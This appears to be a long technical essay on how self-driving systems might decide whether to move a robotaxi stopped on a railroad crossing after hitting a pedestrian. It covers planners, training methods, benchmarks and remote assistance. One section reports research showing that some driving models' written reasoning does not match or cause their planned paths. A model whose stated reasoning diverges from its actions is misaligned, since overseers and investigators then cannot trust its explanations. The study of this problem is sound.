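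### The ethical trajectory planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that accounts for how risk is distributed between people. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A formula fitted to American crash data estimates that harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula uses the masses and speeds involved and the angle of the collision, but not personal characteristics such as age.

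The planner combines five principles:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk across everyone involved.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger.
- The maximum acceptable risk is a limit that the car may exceed only if every path does.

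If no path meets the planner's requirements, it stops considering comfort and progress and chooses on risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

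They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The crossing case shows how much the weights matter. With p at 30% and q at 10%, the illustrative values above give:

| Measure | Stay | Drive forward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Risk to each passenger | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 0.043 | 0.050 |
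| Average difference in risk (equality) | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| Greatest possible harm to one person (maximin) | 1 | 0.5 |

The Bayes and equality principles favour staying, but the maximin principle favours driving forward. With equal weights, driving forward wins by 0.65 to 1.06 because the maximin numbers are so much larger. It would still win if the chance of a train were one in 10,000, since the maximin principle ignores probability. In that case, the maximum acceptable risk should prevent the mistake of driving forward, because staying would fall within any sensible limit and driving forward would not. It cannot prevent the mistake when both options exceed the limit.

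The harm formula also depends on how much a collision changes a person's speed. Like a score based on kinetic energy, it would therefore miss most of the harm of rolling slowly over someone.

### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A collision between a car and a truck, for example, is worse for the people in the car, and a driver may be unaware of a vehicle in the blind spot even if that vehicle's sensors detect the driver perfectly. The paper also mentions a published objection that Geisslinger's ethical principles can contradict each other, as they do in the table above.

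Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three planners in 683 simulated scenarios. An egoistic planner minimised the risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic one minimised it from everyone else's, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst total risk, because it exposed the car to much more risk without consistently protecting others much better.

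The collective planner's total is good partly because the researchers measured it with the same score that the planner minimised. They also set other road users' uncertainty by hand, and those road users didn't react to the car. The trade-off between the car's risk and everyone else's is more informative, because it suggests that a small increase in the car's risk can reduce the risk to others by a larger amount.

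Their most useful idea for the crossing case is that the car should consider how well other people can predict its movements. Someone beside the wheels may be trying to crawl away and needs to know whether the car is about to move. A spoken warning and a two-second pause could reduce that person's risk without changing the car's path.

### Who sets the weights

Small changes to the weights can produce very different driving. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) reports that its planner could drive so cautiously that it never needed emergency braking, or pass parked obstacles so fast that it always needed emergency braking to avoid a collision. The paper describes choosing suitable values as challenging.

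Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to settle the weights, and suggest that countries or individual users might choose different ones. Letting users choose the weights between people is a bad idea, because the passenger would choose and the pedestrian would bear the result. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander treat informed consent and the acceptance of risk as primary questions, and want the ethical principles behind a car's decisions stated explicitly.

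A regulator could do this without debating abstract weights. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that manufacturers identify situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with people's safety, and demonstrate what their cars will do, including when the system's confidence drops. For the crossing case, a company could publish its own version of the break-even table. Most people can judge whether a car should drive forward when there is a one in ten chance that someone is underneath, even though they can't judge whether a maximin weight of one third is reasonable.

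### Passengers against pedestrians

A company has reasons to favour its passengers. It has promised them a safe trip, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite research that people have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them above all else. But a pedestrian has no protection and did not agree to the trip. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants might hit a pedestrian rather than another vehicle, because that collision is less dangerous to the people inside.

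In the break-even formula, doubling the weight on the passengers doubles L. At a 5% chance of a train, the car would then drive forward with up to a 22% chance that someone is underneath, instead of 11%. European law appears to forbid this extra weight. A European Commission regulation bars a system from ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of people inside it, or from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of that regulation but left both clauses in place.

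The clause on people outside the car rules out giving them less protection, but not more. It also seems to permit counting everyone equally, which is the most defensible choice. Two passengers would then count for more than one pedestrian only because there are two of them.

In the crossing case, the dispute over how to weight the passengers matters only when they are stuck in the car and a train is possible but unlikely. If they have left, there is nobody in the car to favour. If a train is more than 50% likely, driving forward is better for the pedestrian as well, so the answer is the same however the passengers are weighted.

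### Errors in the estimates

A small error in estimating p could change the decision. However, the two options are almost equally bad near the break-even point, so the wrong choice there adds little expected harm. Suppose q is 10%, which puts the break-even point at 25%. If p is actually 30% but the car estimates 20%, it drives forward when it should stay, and the expected harm rises from 0.13 to 0.15.

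Large errors in p are much worse. If p is really 80% but the planner uses zero because the tracking software has dropped the pedestrian, the expected harm rises from 0.18 to 0.40. The Cruise car made this kind of mistake. When a person disappears after a collision, the system should therefore raise its estimate of p. How to train a system to do that is a separate problem.

Small errors can also make a planner that recalculates many times a second start, stop and restart the car as its estimate crosses back and forth over the break-even point. This could injure the pedestrian and still leave the car on the track. Engineers can prevent this switching by requiring a clear advantage before the car changes from one action to the other. The car should still stop at once if it detects new evidence of a person under the wheels, unless the train is too close.

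### Responsibility

Another objection is that adding up harms ignores who caused the danger. Gerdes and Thornton repeat an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists. A planner that minimises harm would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. This punishes people for protecting themselves and may discourage others from wearing helmets.

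Geisslinger's responsibility principle gives less weight to the safety of someone who has broken a traffic rule. This could discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of driverless cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. But suppose the pedestrian in the crossing case crossed illegally and the planner halves the weight on their safety. With a 10% chance of a train, the break-even chance that the pedestrian is underneath the car doubles from 25% to 50%, so the car would drive forward even if that chance were 40%. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that their system can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

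A better version of the objection is that the car may injure someone by moving, which many people think is worse than failing to protect someone. A planner could reflect this by giving double weight to the harm the car causes when it moves, which would lower the break-even value from 25% to 11%. But the robotaxi also carried its passengers onto the track, so it is hard to justify doubling the weight of one harm and not the other.

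Blame is better left to investigators and courts, who have time to find out what happened.

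## How a learned system could acquire this judgement

Engineers would have to train a driving system to estimate the probability that a pedestrian who has disappeared from view is under the car, and to act on that estimate, because they can't set the probability by hand. The training material can come from recordings of human drivers, trial and error in simulation, scenes generated by a world model, or the text and images that language models learn from. Most developers now combine several of these.

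### Imitating human drivers

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did. The software gives the model a recorded scene, compares the path it outputs with the path the driver took, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The method needs no simulator or definition of good driving, and it works well in ordinary traffic, which makes up most of the recordings.

Imitation learning works poorly where there are few examples to copy. Even a large fleet's recordings would contain very few cars stuck on a track, let alone one with a person underneath. Nearly every car recorded on the rails kept moving, so the model may drive off after the collision simply because it was trained to copy that behavior.

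Another problem with imitation is that errors compound. Suppose a model chooses ten actions a second and makes a mistake in one of every 1,000. Over ten seconds it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later actions. But a mistake takes the car somewhere the human driver never went, where the model has less relevant training data and is more likely to make further mistakes. If the model never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of bad actions is about εT²/2, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of actions. In this example, that is five instead of 0.1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors can grow with the square of T.

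One remedy is to let the model drive and ask an expert what they would have done in the situations it gets into. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes another that doesn't need further answers from an expert. Copying 30 million examples was not enough, so the training also shifted the recorded car out of position to teach the model to recover, and penalised collisions. Both remedies help a car that has drifted out of its lane, but they help less in the crossing case because no driver is an expert at it.

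### Trial and error in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives a reward for good results, such as progress, and a penalty for bad ones, such as a crash. The software then makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. The model can crash a million times without hurting anyone, and it can find responses that appear in no recording of human driving.

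There is good evidence that this helps. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers added reinforcement learning to imitation and reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by more than 38%. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by researchers at Apple, used no human recordings. Its simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of themselves and eventually averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. That figure applies only to the simulator, where the other drivers don't behave quite like people. Other developers can now use ready-made tools for this kind of training. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists a reinforcement learning framework called AlpaGym and a simulator called AlpaSim.

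The main difficulty in the crossing case is the reward. Developers often end a simulated run at the first collision, since the car has already failed, so the model isn't trained on what to do afterwards. They would have to let the run continue and score the harm to the pedestrian, the passengers and the people on the train.

The run must also last long enough to include the train's arrival. If the score covers only the six seconds after each decision, staying on the track appears safe for the first 14 seconds of a 20-second warning. By the time the train's arrival falls within those six seconds, the car no longer has the eight seconds it needs to creep off the track.

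The mix of simulated scenes also affects which probabilities the model learns. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a train, and the simulator puts the pedestrian under the car in 10% of the runs in which they disappear. With the illustrative harm values from the break-even calculation, driving forward has an expected harm of 0.05 and staying has 0.11, so the model learns to drive. If pedestrians who disappear are really under the car 40% of the time, driving has an expected harm of 0.20 and staying has 0.14, so the model has learned the wrong action. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each run by how common it is in reality, but that requires knowing how often a pedestrian who drops out of view ends up under the car.

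### World models

A world model is a learned simulator. It takes the last few seconds of sensor data and the car's next action, and generates the sensor data that would follow. Repeating this step produces a whole scene. Engineers can request scenes that their fleet has never recorded, without building the streets and people by hand.

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it with text, a scene layout or the car's movements. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant on the road. Wayve, a British self-driving company, has a similar series of models called GAIA. With GAIA-2 (2025), engineers can set the weather, the country and the positions of other road users, and the model generates matching video for several camera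 views.

A convincing video can still have the wrong physics. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulations of moving and colliding balls, where the correct motion can be calculated exactly. The models were almost perfect on scenes like those in their training data, and larger models with more varied data got better at new combinations of familiar elements. But they failed when speeds or sizes were outside the training range. They tended to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a general law.

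This is partly encouraging, because the crossing case mostly combines familiar things. A world model can probably generate a robotaxi, a pedestrian and a flashing signal together. However, the car's choice depends on whether a body beside a wheel rolls clear or goes under when the car starts to move, which is much less familiar. Few recordings show this, and researchers can't stage it with people, though they could compare the model's output with tests on crash dummies. A world model that generates only images and lidar also leaves out the resistance at the wheels, which eventually stopped the Cruise car.

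How people behave in an emergency is just as hard to check. A trapped pedestrian might shout, bang on the bodywork or lie still, and frightened passengers might refuse to get out. If the generated passengers always leave promptly, a driving model trained on them will learn to rely on prompt exits.

### Models that reason before acting

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model trained on a vast amount of text and images. That material includes a lot about trains, trapped people and sleeping passengers, and developers hope it can make up for missing driving examples. They then train the model further to output a path, often after a short written explanation called a reasoning trace.

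Some of the best-documented models of this kind are the Alpamayo models from the chip-maker NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company makes reasoning traces from recorded driving. An annotator first watches only the two seconds of footage that end about half a second before the driver reacts to something, and marks whatever could affect the decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the decisions that match what the driver did from a list of seven for speed and eight for steering, and writes a sentence linking the decision to its causes. Hiding the later footage at first keeps annotators from citing events the driver couldn't yet have seen. People label roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

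Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to output paths. Each path has 64 points over about six seconds, with an acceleration and a curvature for each point.
2. The model learns from the labelled examples to write a reasoning trace, followed by the path that goes with it.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards sound reasoning, as judged by a larger AI model, as well as good paths and agreement between the path and the trace.

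In the car, a separate decoder produces the path by refining random numbers in ten steps, using the main model's internal representation of the images and the trace. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in challenging cases than a version that outputs only paths. In simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

This method would lose some of the most useful examples for the crossing case. Annotators discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which makes sense for a model that learns by imitation, but they would probably also discard a clip of a car breaking a crossing gate to escape a train. The two-second history is also too short. In the crossing case, the lights start to flash a few seconds after the collision, and by then the model's input no longer contains any image of the pedestrian.

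Labels of this kind can also give the wrong reason. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts the car's movement from a recording, uses several vision-language models to generate explanations for it, and keeps the reason they agree on most. But a driver may brake near a crossing because of a pedestrian, a bump or a noise from the back seat, and agreement between models doesn't show which it was.

Alpamayo 2 Super, the newest Alpamayo model, has 34 billion parameters and uses up to seven cameras. NVIDIA suggests using it offline as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. In the company's tests, it seems to drive only slightly better than the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The closest of six proposed paths was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one for Super and 0.916 metres for Nano. In closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next, Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and Nano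 scored 1.37 ± 0.10.

Waymo and Wayve have published similar work. Waymo's *EMMA* (2024) describes a research model built on Google's Gemini. Writing out its reasoning improved its planning by 6.7%, but it could process only a few camera frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. Wayve's LINGO-2 (2024) comments on its driving as it drives. *SimLingo* (2025), which Wayve researchers co-wrote, trains a model on several different instructions for the same scene, each with its own path, so the model can't do well by relying on the images alone.

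### Fast planners and slow reasoners

Reasoning takes time, and Yu and colleagues describe the tension between slow deliberation and control within milliseconds as unresolved. In road tests, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to get from images to a path. nuVLA, a driving model introduced in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), took 202 milliseconds when it output only a path and 1,712 when it first wrote out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning did not improve its planning score, which was 70.2 out of 100 with written reasoning and 70.9 without.

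The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels less than a metre in 99 milliseconds but more than 14 metres in 1,712. The slower model would be useless for emergency braking. Developers can save time by keeping the trace short or by producing the whole path in one step, as *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) does, instead of one number at a time.

They can also run a fast planner and a slow reasoner side by side. In DriveVLM-Dual, a 2024 design from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, a vision-language model proposes a rough path at a low rate and a conventional planner refines it at a high rate. Waymo described a related design in December 2025. One part of its model combines sensor data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a car is on fire beside an open lane. The fast part detects enough room to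 pass, but the vision-language model can recommend turning round.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a fast detector flags an unusual scene and a slower language model chooses among several fallback plans. While the vehicle waits for that choice, the planner allows only movements that keep all of those plans possible.

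This would work well in the crossing case. The fast planner brakes after the collision and the car holds still, so it can still either drive off or stay. If the car has 12 seconds to look for the pedestrian, a reasoner that takes 1.7 seconds can run seven times, with new images each time.

This design is weakest at the handover to the slow reasoner. The Cruise car's software mistook its collision for an ordinary side impact, so a slow reasoner that ran only in unusual scenes might never have started. Engineers could avoid this with a simple rule. Any contact with a person or an unidentified object would start the slow reasoner, and the car would stay still until the reasoner produced an answer or a train was close.

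### Benchmarks of rare scenes

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, WOD-E2E, contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 22 hours in total. Waymo selected situations that it estimates occur less than 0.03% of the time in daily driving. Human raters scored possible paths for the same scene from 0 to 10. If a model's path closely follows a rated path, it receives that path's score, and it loses points as it moves away. Poutine, the winning model in Waymo's 2025 challenge, scored 7.99.

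Ratings like these are better suited to conflicts than recordings alone, because a rater can prefer a path that the driver didn't take. But raters are limited to what the car's sensors recorded. In the crossing case, they would have to guess whether the pedestrian was underneath. Averaging the ratings could also hide disagreement. If half the raters gave moving a 9 and half gave it a 1, the average of 5 would look like mild disapproval.

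Huang and colleagues built a larger dataset with written explanations. They started with more than 100,000 clips from the logs of Motional, a self-driving company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored 5 or more. A clip qualified only if something unusual had changed how the car drove. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. Only about 80 (0.4%) scored 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and severe conflicts between rules.

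Each clip has three kinds of label. Spatial labels describe where things are and how they move. Decision labels explain what the recorded driver did. Counterfactual labels rate alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. The table shows how training on these labels affected nuVLA, which did not write out its reasoning during these tests. Alpamayo-1.5 had no training on this dataset.

| Model and labels | Planning score | Average distance from recorded path (metres) |
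|---|---|---|
| nuVLA, recorded paths only | 65.0 | 1.94 |
| nuVLA, with spatial labels | 70.6 | 1.60 |
| nuVLA, with decision labels | 70.9 | 1.68 |
| nuVLA, with decision and counterfactual labels | 72.0 | 1.61 |
| nuVLA, with all three | 73.1 | 1.56 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.5 | 2.93 |

The decision labels help, but the way Huang and colleagues made them limits what they can teach about conflicting duties. The researchers instructed the labelling model to treat the recorded path as correct and, if the images or traffic signals seem inconsistent with that path, to interpret the scene in a way that justifies it. The instructions also rank four priorities, from highest to lowest: avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law (including rail-crossing rules), allowing for road geometry and comfort, and driving efficiently. The labelling model uses this ranking only to explain what the driver did, not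 to judge whether it was right.

Suppose one driver stays on a railroad track after hitting someone and another in the same position drives off. Each label has to justify what the driver did, so a model trained on both learns that drivers sometimes stay and sometimes leave, but not which facts should decide between the two. Human experts also removed cases that were still ambiguous after review, which makes the labels more consistent but probably removes many of the scenes in which duties conflict.

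The counterfactual labels are more useful because they judge actions that nobody took. They may also be the hardest to get right, since human reviewers agreed with the labelling model's first attempt only 76% of the time, compared with 85% for decisions. But three categories are too few for the crossing case. With a person under the car and a train coming, both staying and moving are unsafe, and the labels can't show which is worse.

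The planning score is similarly biased towards the recorded driver. It multiplies penalties for collisions and leaving the road by a weighted sum in which similarity to the recorded path counts for half. If the recorded driver stayed on the track and the train happened to be late, a model that drove off could lose up to 50 of 100 points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels explain observed behaviour and don't identify the best action. They also note that other road users in the test replay their recorded movements, so the test can't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

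### Whether the stated reasoning causes the action

A model might write that it is stopping for a pedestrian and output a path unrelated to that sentence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models for this. They changed the meaning of a model's explanation, for example from moving left to moving right, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. They also tried deleting the explanation. Since any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the shift produced by a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

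| Model | Changed decision (metres) | Deleted explanation (metres) | Blanked cameras (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

The presence of an explanation affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its content did. Changing the decision had no clear effect on ORION. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning, but its largest shift was only about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras.

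A weak response may be appropriate, because a good model should resist a false sentence that puts a truck on the right when the cameras show it on the left. In the experiment, the images influenced the path much more than the text did, which is arguably how it should be. A mismatch between the model's own, unedited explanation and its path is more worrying. When AutoVLA stated a direction, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give.

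That result may exaggerate the problem. Alpamayo's explanations often concern small movements within a lane, but Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of the line the car started on. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of that line. A fairer test would measure the movement relative to the lane.

There is also evidence that training can strengthen the link between reasoning and action. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved their agreement by 37%. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested lacked this training. Alpamayo-1.5 had it and responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but its stated direction matched its path no more often than Alpamayo-R1's did.

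Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object named as the reason in a model's explanation, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation.

In the nuVLA results, training on explanations improved the model's driving even when it wrote none while driving, perhaps because the training taught it which parts of a scene matter. This suggests that reasoning can help without causing the action at the time. That is good for safety, but it makes the model's written explanations less useful to investigators. After a collision on a crossing, a trace that reads "holding still because a person may be underneath" would be weak evidence of why the car held still.

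### Whether common sense carries over to a new emergency

The best evidence that general knowledge carries over to physical control comes from robot arms. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started as a vision-language model and then learned to control a robot. It succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model without vision-language training. When asked for an improvised hammer, it chose a rock, although its robot training had included nothing similar. A car would be making the same kind of connection if it inferred that a person who vanished after an impact may be underneath it.

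Driving models have done worse. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. It distinguishes active causes, such as a green light, from dormant ones, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out, and from distractors, such as a parked car that makes no difference. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, while four scored below the 46% or so expected from random guessing, given the mix of question types.

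Training a model to drive also seems to damage its general reasoning. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built from. NVIDIA similarly reports that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on the company's driving-reasoning benchmark, while the driving model Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. But general-purpose models can't drive. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified positions in a scene less than 3% of the time. In the crossing case, such a model might correctly explain that someone could be under the car but still misjudge where the wheels are.

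Chembu and colleagues also asked models for a path under a changed premise, such as a light that had turned red. Most either overreacted or kept to their original path, and models that answered the questions well did not produce better paths. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also doesn't cover the main difficulty in the crossing case, because its questions concern visible objects and the pedestrian has disappeared.

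Common sense learned from text can improve a model's actions, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably in a driving emergency. A direct test would be to remove every recording of one kind of emergency from the training data and then check whether the model can handle it.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A system that can't handle a new emergency might still detect that it is new. One method is to train several models on the same data and treat differences between their outputs as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar. Another is to measure how far a scene is from those in the training data. Sinha and colleagues do this with a language model's numerical summary of the scene, which is fast to compute.

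These methods can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs. Several driving models can also make the same wrong prediction, for example if each has learned that cars on a track keep moving.

The crossing case is particularly hard for such detectors because everything in it is familiar. After the pedestrian drops out of view, the cameras may show only a stationary car at an ordinary crossing. The unusual event happened several seconds earlier, so a detector that examines only the current images would probably miss it. Engineers can work around this with a direct check for a collision on a mapped crossing, but only because somebody has already thought of that combination.

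### The abilities the crossing case demands

The table lists four abilities that a car would need in the crossing case.

| Ability | Evidence | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a vanished person | Research trackers can follow objects that are briefly hidden | Partly |
| Inferring contact from sound and wheel slip | The Cruise car detected wheel slip but misinterpreted it | No |
| Foreseeing the train | Waymo's cars respond to crossing lights, with some failures | Partly |
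| Telling passengers to leave at the right moment | Robotaxis can play messages, but published driving models output only a path | No |

Simulation is a good way to train a car to keep track of people after they disappear from view, because the simulator still has their true positions. *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov et al., 2021) used simulated data to train a tracker that keeps estimating an object's position while something blocks the view. Engineers could do the same with simulated pedestrians who fall beside or beneath a car. The model would also need much more than two seconds of history.

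Contact may be the easiest of the four to learn. On a closed track, engineers can drive slowly into a crash dummy, a kerb and a fallen branch while recording the microphones, wheel speeds and motor torque. A model could learn from these recordings to tell the three objects apart without endangering anyone. Waymo's cars already use microphones to detect sirens, but recognising a muffled thump or a shout from under the car is a different task.

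The planner has to connect flashing lights with a collision up to 20 seconds away. A vision-language model can easily generate text describing that connection, but Alpamayo-R1's planned paths cover only about six seconds and nuVLA's cover five. The planner would need a separate estimate of what happens after the path ends. Otherwise, it could rate stopping on the rails as safe because no train arrives in the next six seconds.

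These models have no output for telling passengers to leave. Alpamayo-R1 outputs an acceleration and a curvature, but it can't unlock a door or speak. Adding those actions is simple, but learning when to use them is harder because the training data would need realistic times for different passengers to get out of a car.

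## Help from remote staff, passengers and the railroad

If a robotaxi can't detect whether someone is underneath it, remote staff can look through its cameras, passengers can get out and look, and a railroad may be able to hold a train. All of this takes time, and in the crossing case the train may arrive 20 seconds after the lights start to flash.

### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, off-site staff answer a driverless car's questions or suggest a path, but do not steer it continuously. The car usually starts the exchange. When a Motional car encounters an ambiguous situation, it stops and sends staff a description and a proposed plan. A worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. The car then checks the path against its own sensors and follows it only if it is safe.

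In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so delay in the video is dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be too long. A car going 30 miles an hour travels about four metres in that time.

Much of the public information about this work comes from Markey's inquiry. In February 2026 he wrote to seven companies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a day later, at a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. All seven companies, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, had replied by the end of March. The table combines their letters with figures they later gave Markey's office.

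| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Location of staff | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from one tool for short moves at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | No |
| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 back | Nevada | No |
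| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, 500 at worst | Michigan | No |
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |

These delays matter less for remote assistance than for remote driving, though Markey's office treats them as a serious risk. Waymo's overseas staff add about 0.2 seconds to a signal's round trip, or 1% of the minimum warning time. A worker needs much longer than that to understand the scene and reply. In its letter, Waymo gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds" but doesn't give the worst case, which matters more for a car on a railroad track.

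Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Each worker answers one request at a time, from any car in the fleet, rather than watching particular cars. About half of the 70 work in the United States, and only a senior team there handles collisions.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo for the time, location and delay of remote help in each relevant incident, but those answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Senator Edward J. Markey's office said he would introduce a bill to set standards for the location, delay and qualifications of remote staff and require reporting.

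### What staff can answer in ten seconds

Suppose the robotaxi in the crossing case contacts remote staff when the lights start to flash, and a worker connects at once. The table gives estimates of what the worker could learn in ten seconds.

| Question | Answer within ten seconds? |
|---|---|
| Did the car hit a person? | Probably, from a replay of the collision |
| Is there room beyond the track? | Yes, if the cameras have a clear view |
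| May the car break the gate? | Yes, if the company has already set a policy |
| Can the passengers get out? | Only if staff can see or hear them |
| Is anyone under the car? | Only if a camera covers the space |
| Can the train stop? | No, unless staff already have the railroad on the line |

Remote staff at some companies have better tools for helping in an emergency than those at others. Motional's staff have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car, so they couldn't tell whether a passenger was asleep. Tesla's staff can talk to riders, unlock the doors and move the car a short distance forward or back.

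Remote help is useful only if the car waits for it, and Cruise's staff connected when the car was already moving. Waymo's letter suggests its cars may not wait either. Collision alerts should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the software is "designed to pull over with or without this confirmation" after it detects a collision. The letter doesn't describe any check for a person underneath. In Santa Monica, the car moved to the kerb only after a remote worker gave it directions, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was right to wait, but a single case doesn't show that Waymo's cars always do.

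Staff may also have no way to move a car that won't move itself. Waymo's 2-mile-an-hour tool could move a car four metres in under five seconds, but the company built it to get a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. It only moves the car forward, and as of February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets staff drive a car only after every other option has failed, and trying those options could take up most of the warning time.

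Remote staff also cannot safely supervise a car as it creeps past an injured person. If a worker needs one second to react and the signals take 0.3 seconds in total, a car moving at half a metre per second travels another 65 centimetres before it begins to brake. The car therefore has to detect resistance at the wheels and stop by itself.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed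 the bus, and there was no crash.

This is the only wrong answer the NTSB has documented so far. The Austin school district has reported more than 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and Waymo attributed the problem to software in its school-bus recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB has added a case from 25 March to its investigation, but doesn't mention any remote worker's part in it.

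Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked an American driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither seems likely. The staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this worker was in Michigan. The stop arms were out before the question and after the answer, so a slightly old image would still have shown them.

The office's better question is why the car followed the advice. All seven companies say their software can reject unsafe suggestions. This works well when the suggestion is a path, because the software can check whether a cyclist is in the way. But in Austin the car had asked about a fact that its own software was unsure of, and the answer removed its reason for staying stopped. On a railroad track, a wrong "No" to "Is anyone under the car?" could also remove the car's reason for staying stopped.

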